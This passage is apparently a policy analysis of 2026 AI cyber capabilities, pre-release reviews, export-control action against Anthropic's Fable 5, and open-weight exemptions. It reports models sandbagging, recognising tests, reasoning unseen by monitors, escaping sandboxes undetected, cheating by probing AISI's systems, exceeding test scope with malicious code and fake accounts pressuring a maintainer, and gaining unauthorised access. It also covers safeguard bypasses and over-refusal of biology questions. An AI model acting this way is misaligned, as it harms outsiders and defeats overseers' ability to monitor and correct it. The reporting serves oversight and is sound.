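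The next window before open-weight models catch up has already opened. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two closed models, with their safeguards off, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. Unlike The Last Ones, that network had no planted route for an attacker. If the gap holds, an open-weight model could do the same in the first half of 2027.

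### What a few months are worth

Suppose researchers find a serious flaw in software that runs on 100,000 machines, and every two months owners repair half of the machines that are still vulnerable. The share still vulnerable after t months is 0.5^(t/2), which is 25% (25,000 machines) after four months, about 9% after seven, and about 3% after ten.

With a gap of six to ten months, as in 2025, between 12.5% and 3% of the machines would be exposed when an equally capable open-weight model arrived. With a gap of four to seven months, between 25% and 9% would be. Losing two or three months of preparation therefore doubles or nearly triples the number of exposed machines.

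The result depends heavily on how fast repairs go and how soon they start. The next table adds two less favourable cases. In one, owners take six months to repair half of the remaining machines, as might happen with hospital equipment that staff can't easily switch off. In the other, owners make repairs at the original speed but can start only after two months spent confirming the flaw and writing a fix.

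| Head start | Half repaired every 2 months | Half repaired every 6 months | Half every 2 months, after a 2-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% exposed | 63% exposed | 50% exposed |
| 7 months | 9% exposed | 45% exposed | 18% exposed |
| 10 months | 3% exposed | 31% exposed | 6% exposed |

With a four-month head start, removing the two-month wait would halve the number of exposed machines. Many of Anthropic's findings were still unchecked, so paying more people to check them might protect more machines than restricting the model for another month. If an open-weight releaser publishes a model eleven days after first hosting it, owners have time to repair about 12% of the machines in the fastest case, and hardly any if no fix is available yet.

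Restricting access to a closed model accounts for at most part of this window. Open-weight developers would have needed months to match Mythos Preview even if Anthropic had sold it to everyone in April, though wider access might have made copying easier. The restriction stopped attackers from using Mythos Preview itself during those months. That was valuable if they could have got past its safeguards, and Anthropic said in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for such a model. Once a developer has strong enough safeguards, a general release with monitoring would give every defender the same head start, and the case for limiting access to a short list of partners would be much weaker.

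There is little evidence yet on whether Glasswing prevented attacks. Of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic that had an entry in the public catalogue, VulnCheck knew of only two that attackers had used. Owners may have repaired the others in time, or attackers may never have wanted them. In October 2026 researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to speak of "Black October", and companies that respond to attacks were struggling to keep up. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) sees this as the moment when the risks began to materialise, but also thinks the strain on responders looks like the system working. One would expect a wave of disclosures both if defenders were finally finding old flaws and if attackers were catching up.

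### Who pays for the wait

Organisations outside the chosen group are the first to lose out. After the June expansion, about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. A small company still benefits when Microsoft or Cisco repairs a product it uses. But it gets no such help with software it wrote itself or bought from a minor supplier, and it could not have met a standard based on harm to 100 million people. Its best option was a weaker public model, which could still find many flaws.

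That standard is a sensible way to protect the most people when capacity for checking users is limited. It also gives large companies an advantage over smaller competitors. One partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. A bank outside the programme could not use it, even though criminals might well prefer to target the less protected bank.

Countries are in a similar position. All eleven launch partners are headquartered in the United States. The second group came from more than 15 countries and mostly supplied infrastructure to many others, which spreads the benefit. But a government elsewhere could not use the model to examine its own tax system or hospital network, and it would face the same attackers as everyone else once an open-weight model caught up. Anthropic said it intended to expand much further geographically.

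The programme can burden open-source maintainers even when it includes them. They receive the reports and do much of the repair work, often unpaid, for software that large companies use for free. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, far less than the $100 million it set aside for use of the model.

Anthropic gave up income from selling Mythos Preview generally and paid for partners' free use. If about 50 organisations had shared the credits equally, each would have received $2 million worth at list prices, though running the model presumably cost Anthropic less. After using up their credits, partners would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic also benefited from Glasswing, which Schneier called "a fantastic PR move" and which introduced many of the world's largest software buyers to its most expensive model. A developer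 without such customers, or one whose rival is about to publish a similar model, would have less reason to wait.

### Who chooses the early users

Anthropic and OpenAI at first chose their own partners. In July 2026 CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the Trump administration had begun to decide which organisations could use the latest models. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), the government had also launched "Gold Eagle", a joint programme with industry to find and fix software flaws. One of CNBC's sources said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving who gets new models, and that future programmes like Glasswing would need explicit government approval for each partner.

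A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. The official said that all testing and meetings with government experts are voluntary and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official also pointed to the president's June executive order, which asks companies for early access.

The claims about Gold Eagle rest on anonymous sources, but other events make the denial hard to accept entirely. In June the administration had blocked access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds, and it restored access only after weeks of negotiation. OpenAI limited its next models to "trusted partners" that same month at the government's request. A company that has just seen the government block a competitor's best products may treat a voluntary request much like an order, so the denial could be accurate about the formal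 position and the anonymous sources about the practical one.

In some ways, a government could choose early recipients better than a company could. Officials may know which water systems or hospitals are most vulnerable, and they have no reason to favour a developer's best customers. But they answer to voters in one country, so foreign defenders might have to wait longer. A government that hacks its adversaries also has some interest in flaws staying unpatched, unlike an ordinary software company. Whoever chooses, the organisations left out have little basis for an appeal unless the criteria are public.

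## What can a security review before release find in a closed model?

The June executive order that asks companies for early access is mainly about testing models before wide release. People use "security review" for both this testing and an inspection of the developer's own defences. In a capability test, reviewers try to find out how much a model could help an attacker, while in a weight-security review they check whether an attacker could steal the model. A company can do well on one and badly on the other, since a model that is harmless today may sit on a poorly guarded server.

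### Whether someone could steal the weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights can do everything that someone who downloads an open-weight model can do, including train out the refusals. In some ways, theft is worse than publishing the weights. Hospitals and researchers get none of the benefits of open weights, defenders get no notice to prepare, and the developer may not know that the weights were stolen. A thief could also take a model that its developer had not finished testing or had judged too dangerous to release.

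Weight security is usually graded by the strongest attacker the defences could probably stop. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a scale of this kind with five levels of attacker: amateurs; opportunistic professionals; organised criminals and dishonest employees; the most capable states in their routine operations; and those same states in their top-priority operations.

Anthropic's own scale ties the protection it requires to what the model can do. Anthropic activated the third level when it launched Claude Opus 4, according to the announcement quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude 4 You*. That level has two separate standards. One makes the weights harder to steal, and the other limits misuse of the hosted model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

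A security reviewer has to check things that no test of the model would reveal, such as how many employees can reach the weights and how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. Speed matters because the weights are a large file, and a slower transfer gives the company more chance to notice a theft. A model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. An intruder could send that out in about 22 hours at 100 million bits per second, but would need about 93 days if the company limited outgoing traffic to 1 million bits per second.

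Executive Order 14409 sets up a benchmark for what models can do, not for how well companies guard them. A separate presidential memorandum, issued three days later, tells security agencies to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A model could therefore complete the order's review without anyone checking how easy it would be to steal.

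### The process under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and its text is in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order describes five steps.

1. **Benchmark.** Government agencies develop and maintain a classified process for measuring the advanced hacking abilities of AI models. They had until 1 August to do this.
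2. **Designation.** The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence from communications, decides at what point a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials. A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies.
3. **Government access.** The developer lets the government use a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.
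4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose organisations that will get early access, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
5. **Clearinghouse.** The Treasury, the NSA and other agencies work with companies to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that the flaws are real and distribute repairs. The deadline for setting this up was 2 July.

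Developers take part voluntarily, and the order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a licensing requirement. The clearinghouse could help with the problem that slowed Project Glasswing, where people could not check findings and write fixes fast enough. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the order provides no new money and that the Treasury did not specifically request any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

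Under the order, the 30 days of government access come before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Many summaries misstate this. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), for example, describes access for up to thirty days "before release", which most readers would take to mean public release. The order sets no interval between partner access and public release, so the government's total time with a model before the public gets it can vary. Suppose a developer gives the government access on 1 March and its partners access on 31 March. The government will have had the model for 31 days if public release follows the next day, or for three months if the partners use it for two months first.

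The order sets no minimum either, so a developer could offer three days and stay within the limit. The period counts back from a planned release, so it does not clearly apply to models a company keeps for internal use. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on such models.

These steps, the deadlines and the list of responsible officials are public, but the benchmark and the threshold for designation are not. The White House finished the detailed framework for developers in August but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will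 qualify.

### Earlier agreements with CAISI and AISI

American officials were testing closed models before this order. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, access to major new models before and after public release. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, says this testing began in 2024 and that many of the other leading developers joined in 2026. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements did not provide for public reports on the tests.

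De Mooy writes that, days after the president signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI still published findings on Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in September, so the instruction was either narrower than reported or short-lived. Both are open-weight models from China, so the reports don't show what CAISI found in closed American models.

Britain's AISI has tested models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than 30 of them. Here too, developers give access voluntarily. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that in September Anthropic, for the first time, released a model without sending it to AISI. AISI did test the next version, Mythos 5.2, before its release. Conner also asks whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with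 foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose access even to models whose developers want it to test them.

| | CAISI agreements | AISI testing | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | A civilian body in the Commerce Department | A British government institute | The NSA decides which models qualify |
| Subject | Major new models | Hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomy, safeguards and effects on society | Hacking |
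| Timing | Before and after public release | Before release for some models, after it for others | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access |
| Publication | No provision for it in the agreements | AISI publishes many results but withholds dangerous details | Benchmark classified, framework unpublished |

### What AISI learned from two models

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 show what a review can find. Anthropic had made dramatic claims about Mythos Preview and had a commercial interest in people believing them, but AISI could check them independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model was a step up from earlier ones, especially at multi-stage attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, it solved 73% of expert-level hacking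 puzzles and took over The Last Ones, a simulated company network, in three of ten attempts.

AISI then received a newer version of the same model, the one that completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

AISI also tested both models on its six longest individual tasks, each of which it thought would take a human expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and it also solved the sixth once AISI lifted a limit on how much text the model could process. For comparison, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, could reliably complete tasks that take an expert about 16 minutes.

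These results gave the British government an early warning that it could pass on. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on their defences. The results are less useful for deciding which model is more dangerous. If two equally good models succeeded nine times in twenty attempts between them, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six to three about 37% of the time. AISI would need many more attempts to tell whether such a gap reflected a real difference between the models.

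The tests also could not establish an upper limit on either model's ability. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, so the results don't show whether the models could complete one that would take a week. Performance on the simulated networks was still improving when the attempts reached AISI's token limit. AISI's figures are best read as the minimum the models can do against undefended networks.

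Because AISI also tests for dangers other than hacking, it can find problems that a hacking benchmark would miss. In one biology experiment, non-experts used leading models to write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Their odds of producing a workable set were 4.7 times those of people who had only the internet. AISI also tests safeguards, and has found weaknesses in every system it has examined. But getting past one model's safeguards took about 40 times as much expert effort as getting past those of a model released six months earlier. A closed developer can use these findings to fix weaknesses before release.

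AISI also tested whether models would sabotage AI research. None did so unprompted. When AISI placed them partway through sabotage that had already begun, Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never. A company using Mythos Preview for its own research would want to know this even if the model had no hacking ability.

### What reviewers miss

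Reviewers can easily miss a weakness that rarely appears. Suppose one in every 100,000 attempts gets past a model's safeguards. Reviewers who make 10,000 attempts have only about a 10% chance of seeing it once. If attackers make a million attempts after release, about ten will succeed, and any of those attackers can tell others how they did it. More testing would narrow this gap but could hardly close it, because a popular model has far more users than any review has testers.

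People can also make a model more capable after its review without changing its weights. One way is to add a scaffold, a program that lets the model use tools, break a job into steps and check its work. AISI compared models in a minimal scaffold with the best externally built systems from the same year on a public software engineering test. In late 2024, better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The difference has since narrowed, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds now matter less or developers have not yet built good ones for the newest models.

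The model may also change, and a review of one version is weak evidence about a later one, even if both have the same name. If AISI had stopped after its first tests of Mythos Preview, it would have missed the version that completed Cooling Tower.

Reviewers may not have enough time to find everything they otherwise could. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that faster releases and rising computing costs are putting pressure on reviewers. According to a summary of that article on Note, they sometimes get only days. Thirty days would give them more time, if a developer granted all of it. But difficult tests take time to build as well as to run, and AISI's longest tasks were already too easy for the models it was testing.

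### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. AISI looked for this suspicion in a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网's account of the December study, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). It did not necessarily act differently in those runs.

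Anthropic's audit provides some evidence on whether the model's suspicion that it was being tested affected what it did. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and an automated judge then scored each transcript. In 43% of transcripts, the judge linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how those choices would have differed if the model had not suspected a test. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell whether the audit makes the model look much safer than it is or only slightly safer.

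How far reviewers can trust a test result depends on what they are measuring. A high score on a hacking test is fairly solid evidence of ability, because a model cannot pretend to break into a network. A low score is more ambiguous, since the model might have held back, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but by late 2025 it had no evidence of models doing it spontaneously. Tests of good behaviour are the most vulnerable. Joe O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model might act more cooperatively in testing than in use. Apollo Research (2026) expects this to become harder to detect as models get better at hiding that they have recognised a test.

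Even a high score can mislead if the model cheated. AISI describes a hacking test that was unsolvable because its staff had set it up wrongly. The model instead tried to get into AISI's own testing systems through an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI now searches for cheating automatically, but treats the number of cases it finds as a minimum.

Reviewers often read the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts, partly to catch sandbagging and cheating. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this oversight is weakening. For example, 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, whereas the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. In such cases, reviewers have no written reasoning to check.

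AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed-off environments meant to contain them, while a monitor watched only their actions. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Monitoring therefore helps, but an escape can still happen without raising an alarm.

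### Tests that affect outsiders

Testing a model's worst-case abilities usually means switching off its safeguards and giving it tools, which can endanger people outside the test. In July 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 this way, with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into an outsider's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, but says this caused no real-world harm.

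Anthropic had similar trouble with an outside partner's tests, in which Claude was told that it had no internet access but a configuration mistake had connected it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found only three of the cases. It found the fourth in August, seven months after it happened, and a later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. So even a developer with complete records may take months to discover what its model did.

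In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around limits on its access to data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and informed the agencies. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

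Cutting a model off from the internet during tests protects outsiders, and AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its hacking tests. But this makes the tests less realistic and may make it easier for a model to recognise that its environment is artificial. Reviewers have to accept some loss of accuracy because the people whose systems a test might damage never agreed to take part.

### Who bears the cost and who benefits

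A review burdens the developer mainly by delaying release. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request on 26 June. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, notes that clearance for a broad launch came twelve days later, on 8 July. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, a full 30-day delay would take up between a seventh and a quarter of the time in which a closed developer has something clearly better to sell.

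The developer also has to reveal information it would rather keep secret. Ropes & Gray advises companies to check how the terms protect their intellectual property before agreeing to take part, and warns that courts could later order them to hand over records of the flaws they disclosed. A foreign developer could face trouble at home for giving a model to an American intelligence agency. The Congressional Research Service adds that a government collection of sensitive model details would attract attackers.

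The government gets an early look at what attackers may soon be able to do, and can start repairing its own systems before anyone else has the model. It also takes on some responsibility, because voters could reasonably blame officials who saw a dangerous ability and did nothing. That responsibility is more political than legal, since the order says it creates no rights enforceable against the United States.

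A developer that went through a security review and fixed what reviewers found could cite this as evidence of reasonable care in a negligence case. Ropes & Gray expects that voluntary frameworks with many participants tend to become the standard for judging everyone else. A company that skipped the review might then find it harder to defend itself, even though it had broken no rule.

A review benefits the public only if its findings change something, such as the safeguards, the release date or the software that attackers would target. If reviewers catch 60% of serious problems and developers act on half of those, the review prevents 30% of serious problems. Better tests alone could raise that to at most 50%. The order does not require developers to act on the findings.

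Outsiders often can't tell whether a review made a difference. By the time AISI published its results on Mythos Preview, Anthropic had already announced that it would restrict the model, so the results don't show whether outside testing influenced that decision. The effect of GPT-5.6's twelve-day delay is also unclear. The delay made the public safer if OpenAI used the time to improve its safeguards or its partners used it to repair vulnerable software, but not if officials only needed longer to decide.

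## What happens when restrictions reach only closed models?

In June 2026 the US government forced a closed model off the market, a step beyond delaying one. Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had the strongest safeguards the company had used. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it. Three days later nobody could use either version, while open-weight models that could do some of the same work stayed available.

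### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June to tell them. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm the next day. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security and ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down worldwide and kept its older models online.

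The two sides disagreed about how serious the finding was. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor flaws that were already public. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both accounts.

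Anthropic and the administration both had reasons to present events in their own favor. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted its best product back on sale. The administration had been fighting the company since February, when the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk for refusing to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Amazon's motives are harder to judge, because it is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies the company with computing power and sells access to its models.

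*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws described in Amazon's report when Anthropic later gave them the same tasks. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did nothing to stop an attacker who wanted this help. The government had a better argument about the other abilities a bypass might expose. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit flaws better than any other model. A bypass that reached those abilities would have given attackers something no open-weight model offered. Anthropic replied that nobody had found such a bypass, although testers, including the US government and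 AISI, had spent thousands of hours looking.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The letter allowing this also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). This corrected a flaw in the original order, which could have kept some of the researchers needed to fix the problem away from the model. On 30 June the Commerce Department dropped all the restrictions, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

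By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small model that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming and passes them to the less capable Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the restored model refused basic biology questions. The restrictions also hurt defenders, because Glasswing's partners lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks while attackers kept whatever open-weight models they had.

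Anthropic is drafting a common scale for judging such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how many kinds of attack a technique works for, how much effort an attack takes, how easily people can find the technique, and how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, including weaker models. The last criterion applies marginal risk to safeguards and has the same drawback. As open-weight models improve, the same flaw in a closed model's safeguards would count as less serious.

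### Is using a model an export?

Export controls usually apply to things that cross a border, such as chips, but Fable 5's weights stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which can impose a licence requirement on a single company privately and with immediate effect. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein says this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

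The order covers ordinary users only if the model is controlled technology and letting someone use it counts as releasing that technology. A release to a foreign national in the United States is then a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

The weak point is whether using a model counts as a release of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Fable 5's users receive answers but never see the weights. The government could respond that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled person can reconstruct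 the source code from it with enough work.

The letter's scope was also odd, because it cited a rule about military-intelligence users in specific countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreign nationals from every country. In January, the House of Representatives had also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

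Rozenshtein still considers the authority plausible. It most clearly covers the model weights, but controlling those would affect only the foreign staff who handle them. Some answers might also qualify, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which could include cyberattack tools. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic could not reliably filter out such answers, which the two sides disputed. The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that the letter named the models but no particular answers.

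Legion Legaltech challenged the order in a Washington court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave a judge with little to decide.

Open-weight releasers face much less legal risk under these rules. The regulations exempt software that its maker has already distributed widely. Anthropic might try to use that exemption for a hosted model, but it fits freely downloadable weights far better. Reddie notes that open-weight models had also been excluded from the licensing category created for model weights, since nobody can control their spread after publication. A closed developer could therefore remove much of its legal risk by publishing its model's weights, though it would then lose control of the model.

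### The open-weight exemption

The review framework that the White House showed to AI companies on 4 August also covers only closed models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that these models must have state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define either. *Scoop* also reports that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after their release.

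Reports differ on whose open models are exempt from government review. Ramkumar (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, and Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describe an exemption for open models made by American companies. Axios mentions no such limit, and MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, takes the exemption to include Chinese models. The White House has kept the text private, so outsiders cannot determine which account is correct.

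Which reading is right hardly matters for now, because reviews are voluntary and Chinese developers have little reason to take part. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy made this point in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), saying that the framework was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. The choice of reading would matter a great deal if the government made reviews compulsory and kept the same definition.

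The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

There is a reasonable case for reviewing closed models first. They are usually the most capable, so testing them shows reviewers months in advance what open-weight models will probably be able to do. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested to Axios that the administration had a different motive, which was that it feared a closed-model oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Either way, the exemption covers open-weight releases, where review could make the most difference because the releaser has to find any danger before release, whereas a closed developer can correct a dangerous model afterward.

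### Publishing weights to avoid review

A company that submits a closed model gives the government access to it for up to 30 days. Axios reports that during this time the company must limit its own employees' access, store the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who uses it. A company that publishes the weights avoids all of this. Its customers also don't risk losing the model overnight, as Fable 5's customers did.

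A company could avoid a review by publishing its model's weights, but publishing can cost more than the review. Suppose a company expects a closed model to bring in $100 million a month for ten months, before a better model replaces it. A 30-day delay for review would cost about $100 million. If the company published the weights and other hosts took 40% of its sales, it would lose $400 million. The exemption would change its decision only if publishing cost less than 10% of its sales. The incentive to publish is therefore weak for a company that earns most of its money by selling access, and stronger for one that makes its money elsewhere or was already inclined to publish.

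Meta fits the second description, since it earns most of its money from advertising and has published model weights for years. It offered Muse Spark 1.1 as a closed model on 9 July. On 5 August, the day after the White House meeting, it disclosed that the model had altered an outside company's internal systems during a hacking test. According to MacCarthy, a configuration mistake by Irregular, which ran the test, had connected the model to the internet. By then, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the model's successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argued that this plan should not exempt the new model from the testing that the old one needed.

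Meta went ahead with the release of Muse Spark Open on 15 October. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as version 1.2. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says it has 816 billion weights and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta gave the model additional safety training because the weights would be public. It also tested the model for the most severe risks under its own framework and concluded that it met the thresholds for release. The announcement mentions no government review. Meta promised a full evaluation report "soon", so people could download the model before reading the complete results.

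This is the sequence MacCarthy had warned about, in which a closed model caused an incident and its developer then published a successor on its own judgement. But it is weak evidence that Meta published the weights to avoid review. Ramkumar's sources thought Meta might not have to submit its models, because the framework covers only state-of-the-art hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Muse Spark 1.1 trailed the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one coding measure. Meta's history of open releases would explain the decision just as well. It would be much stronger evidence if Anthropic, OpenAI or Google published the weights of a top model to escape the framework, but as of early December all three had kept their strongest models closed.

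### When a restriction increases misuse

Restrictions on closed models can also move users. This displacement does little damage when a hospital switches to an open-weight model, but it can defeat the purpose of a restriction when a criminal does. Suppose a share *c* of the people trying to misuse a closed model succeed. The government then has the model withdrawn. A share *d* of these misusers switch to an open-weight model, where they succeed at rate *o*, and the rest give up. The withdrawal increases successful misuse if:

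d × o > c

Dividing both sides by *o* gives the break-even share, c ÷ o. If 20% of misusers succeed on the closed model and 60% on the open one, withdrawing the closed model increases successful misuse when more than a third of misusers switch to the open one. The table shows the results for 100 misusers.

| Share who switch | Successes before withdrawal | Successes after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
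| 20% | 20 | 12 |
| One third | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 20 | 30 |
| 80% | 20 | 48 |

The condition treats every success as equally harmful. A closed model is often more capable, so a success with it may do more damage. If a success with the open-weight model did half as much damage, the break-even share would double to two thirds. If misusers did no better on the open-weight model than on the closed one, withdrawal could not increase harm even if all of them switched. The condition also leaves out defenders, who lose access to the closed model too.

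If a developer tightens a filter instead of withdrawing the model, some of the misusers who stay will still succeed. Suppose a new filter cuts misusers' success rate on the closed model from 20% to 10%. Harm then rises if 0.6d + 0.1(1 − d) is greater than 0.2, which happens when more than 20% of misusers switch. This threshold is lower than the one for withdrawal, though a filter will probably drive fewer people away.

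The better a closed model's safeguards are, the more easily a restriction on it can backfire. Withdrawing a well-safeguarded model prevents very little misuse, so a few people switching to an open model could outweigh the benefit. If only 2% of misusers succeeded on the closed model and 60% on the open one, the break-even share of misusers switching would be about 3%. If Anthropic's account of Fable 5's safeguards is accurate, the government withdrew a well-safeguarded model.

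### How large are c, o and d?

Nobody has published the share of real misusers who succeed with a closed model. Tests of safeguards suggest that this share varies widely between companies. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, while Fable 5's testers had found none by the end of June. Anthropic's figure of over 99% is for blocking one known technique, so it doesn't estimate how well the model resists someone who keeps trying new ones.

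Researchers have mostly measured whether open-weight models comply, which is easier to measure than whether the user then does any harm. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. But a model that complies can still fail at the task. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking AISI's simulated company network, but it completed the attack only once in ten attempts. The success rate on an open-weight model may therefore be close to 100% for simple jobs like those in Amazon's report and far lower for a complex attack.

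The share who switch is the least certain of the three, because no published study measures how many misusers move to an open-weight model when they lose access to a closed one. The evidence about ordinary customers is better. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models made up less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, in late 2024, and roughly 61% of usage among its top models by 2026. OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so these figures probably overstate how readily everyone else would move.

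American start-ups and larger businesses widely use Chinese open models, as MacCarthy notes. The Trump administration has considered discouraging this. According to Axios, the options ranged from an official advisory to trade restrictions that would effectively cut off American access without a licence.

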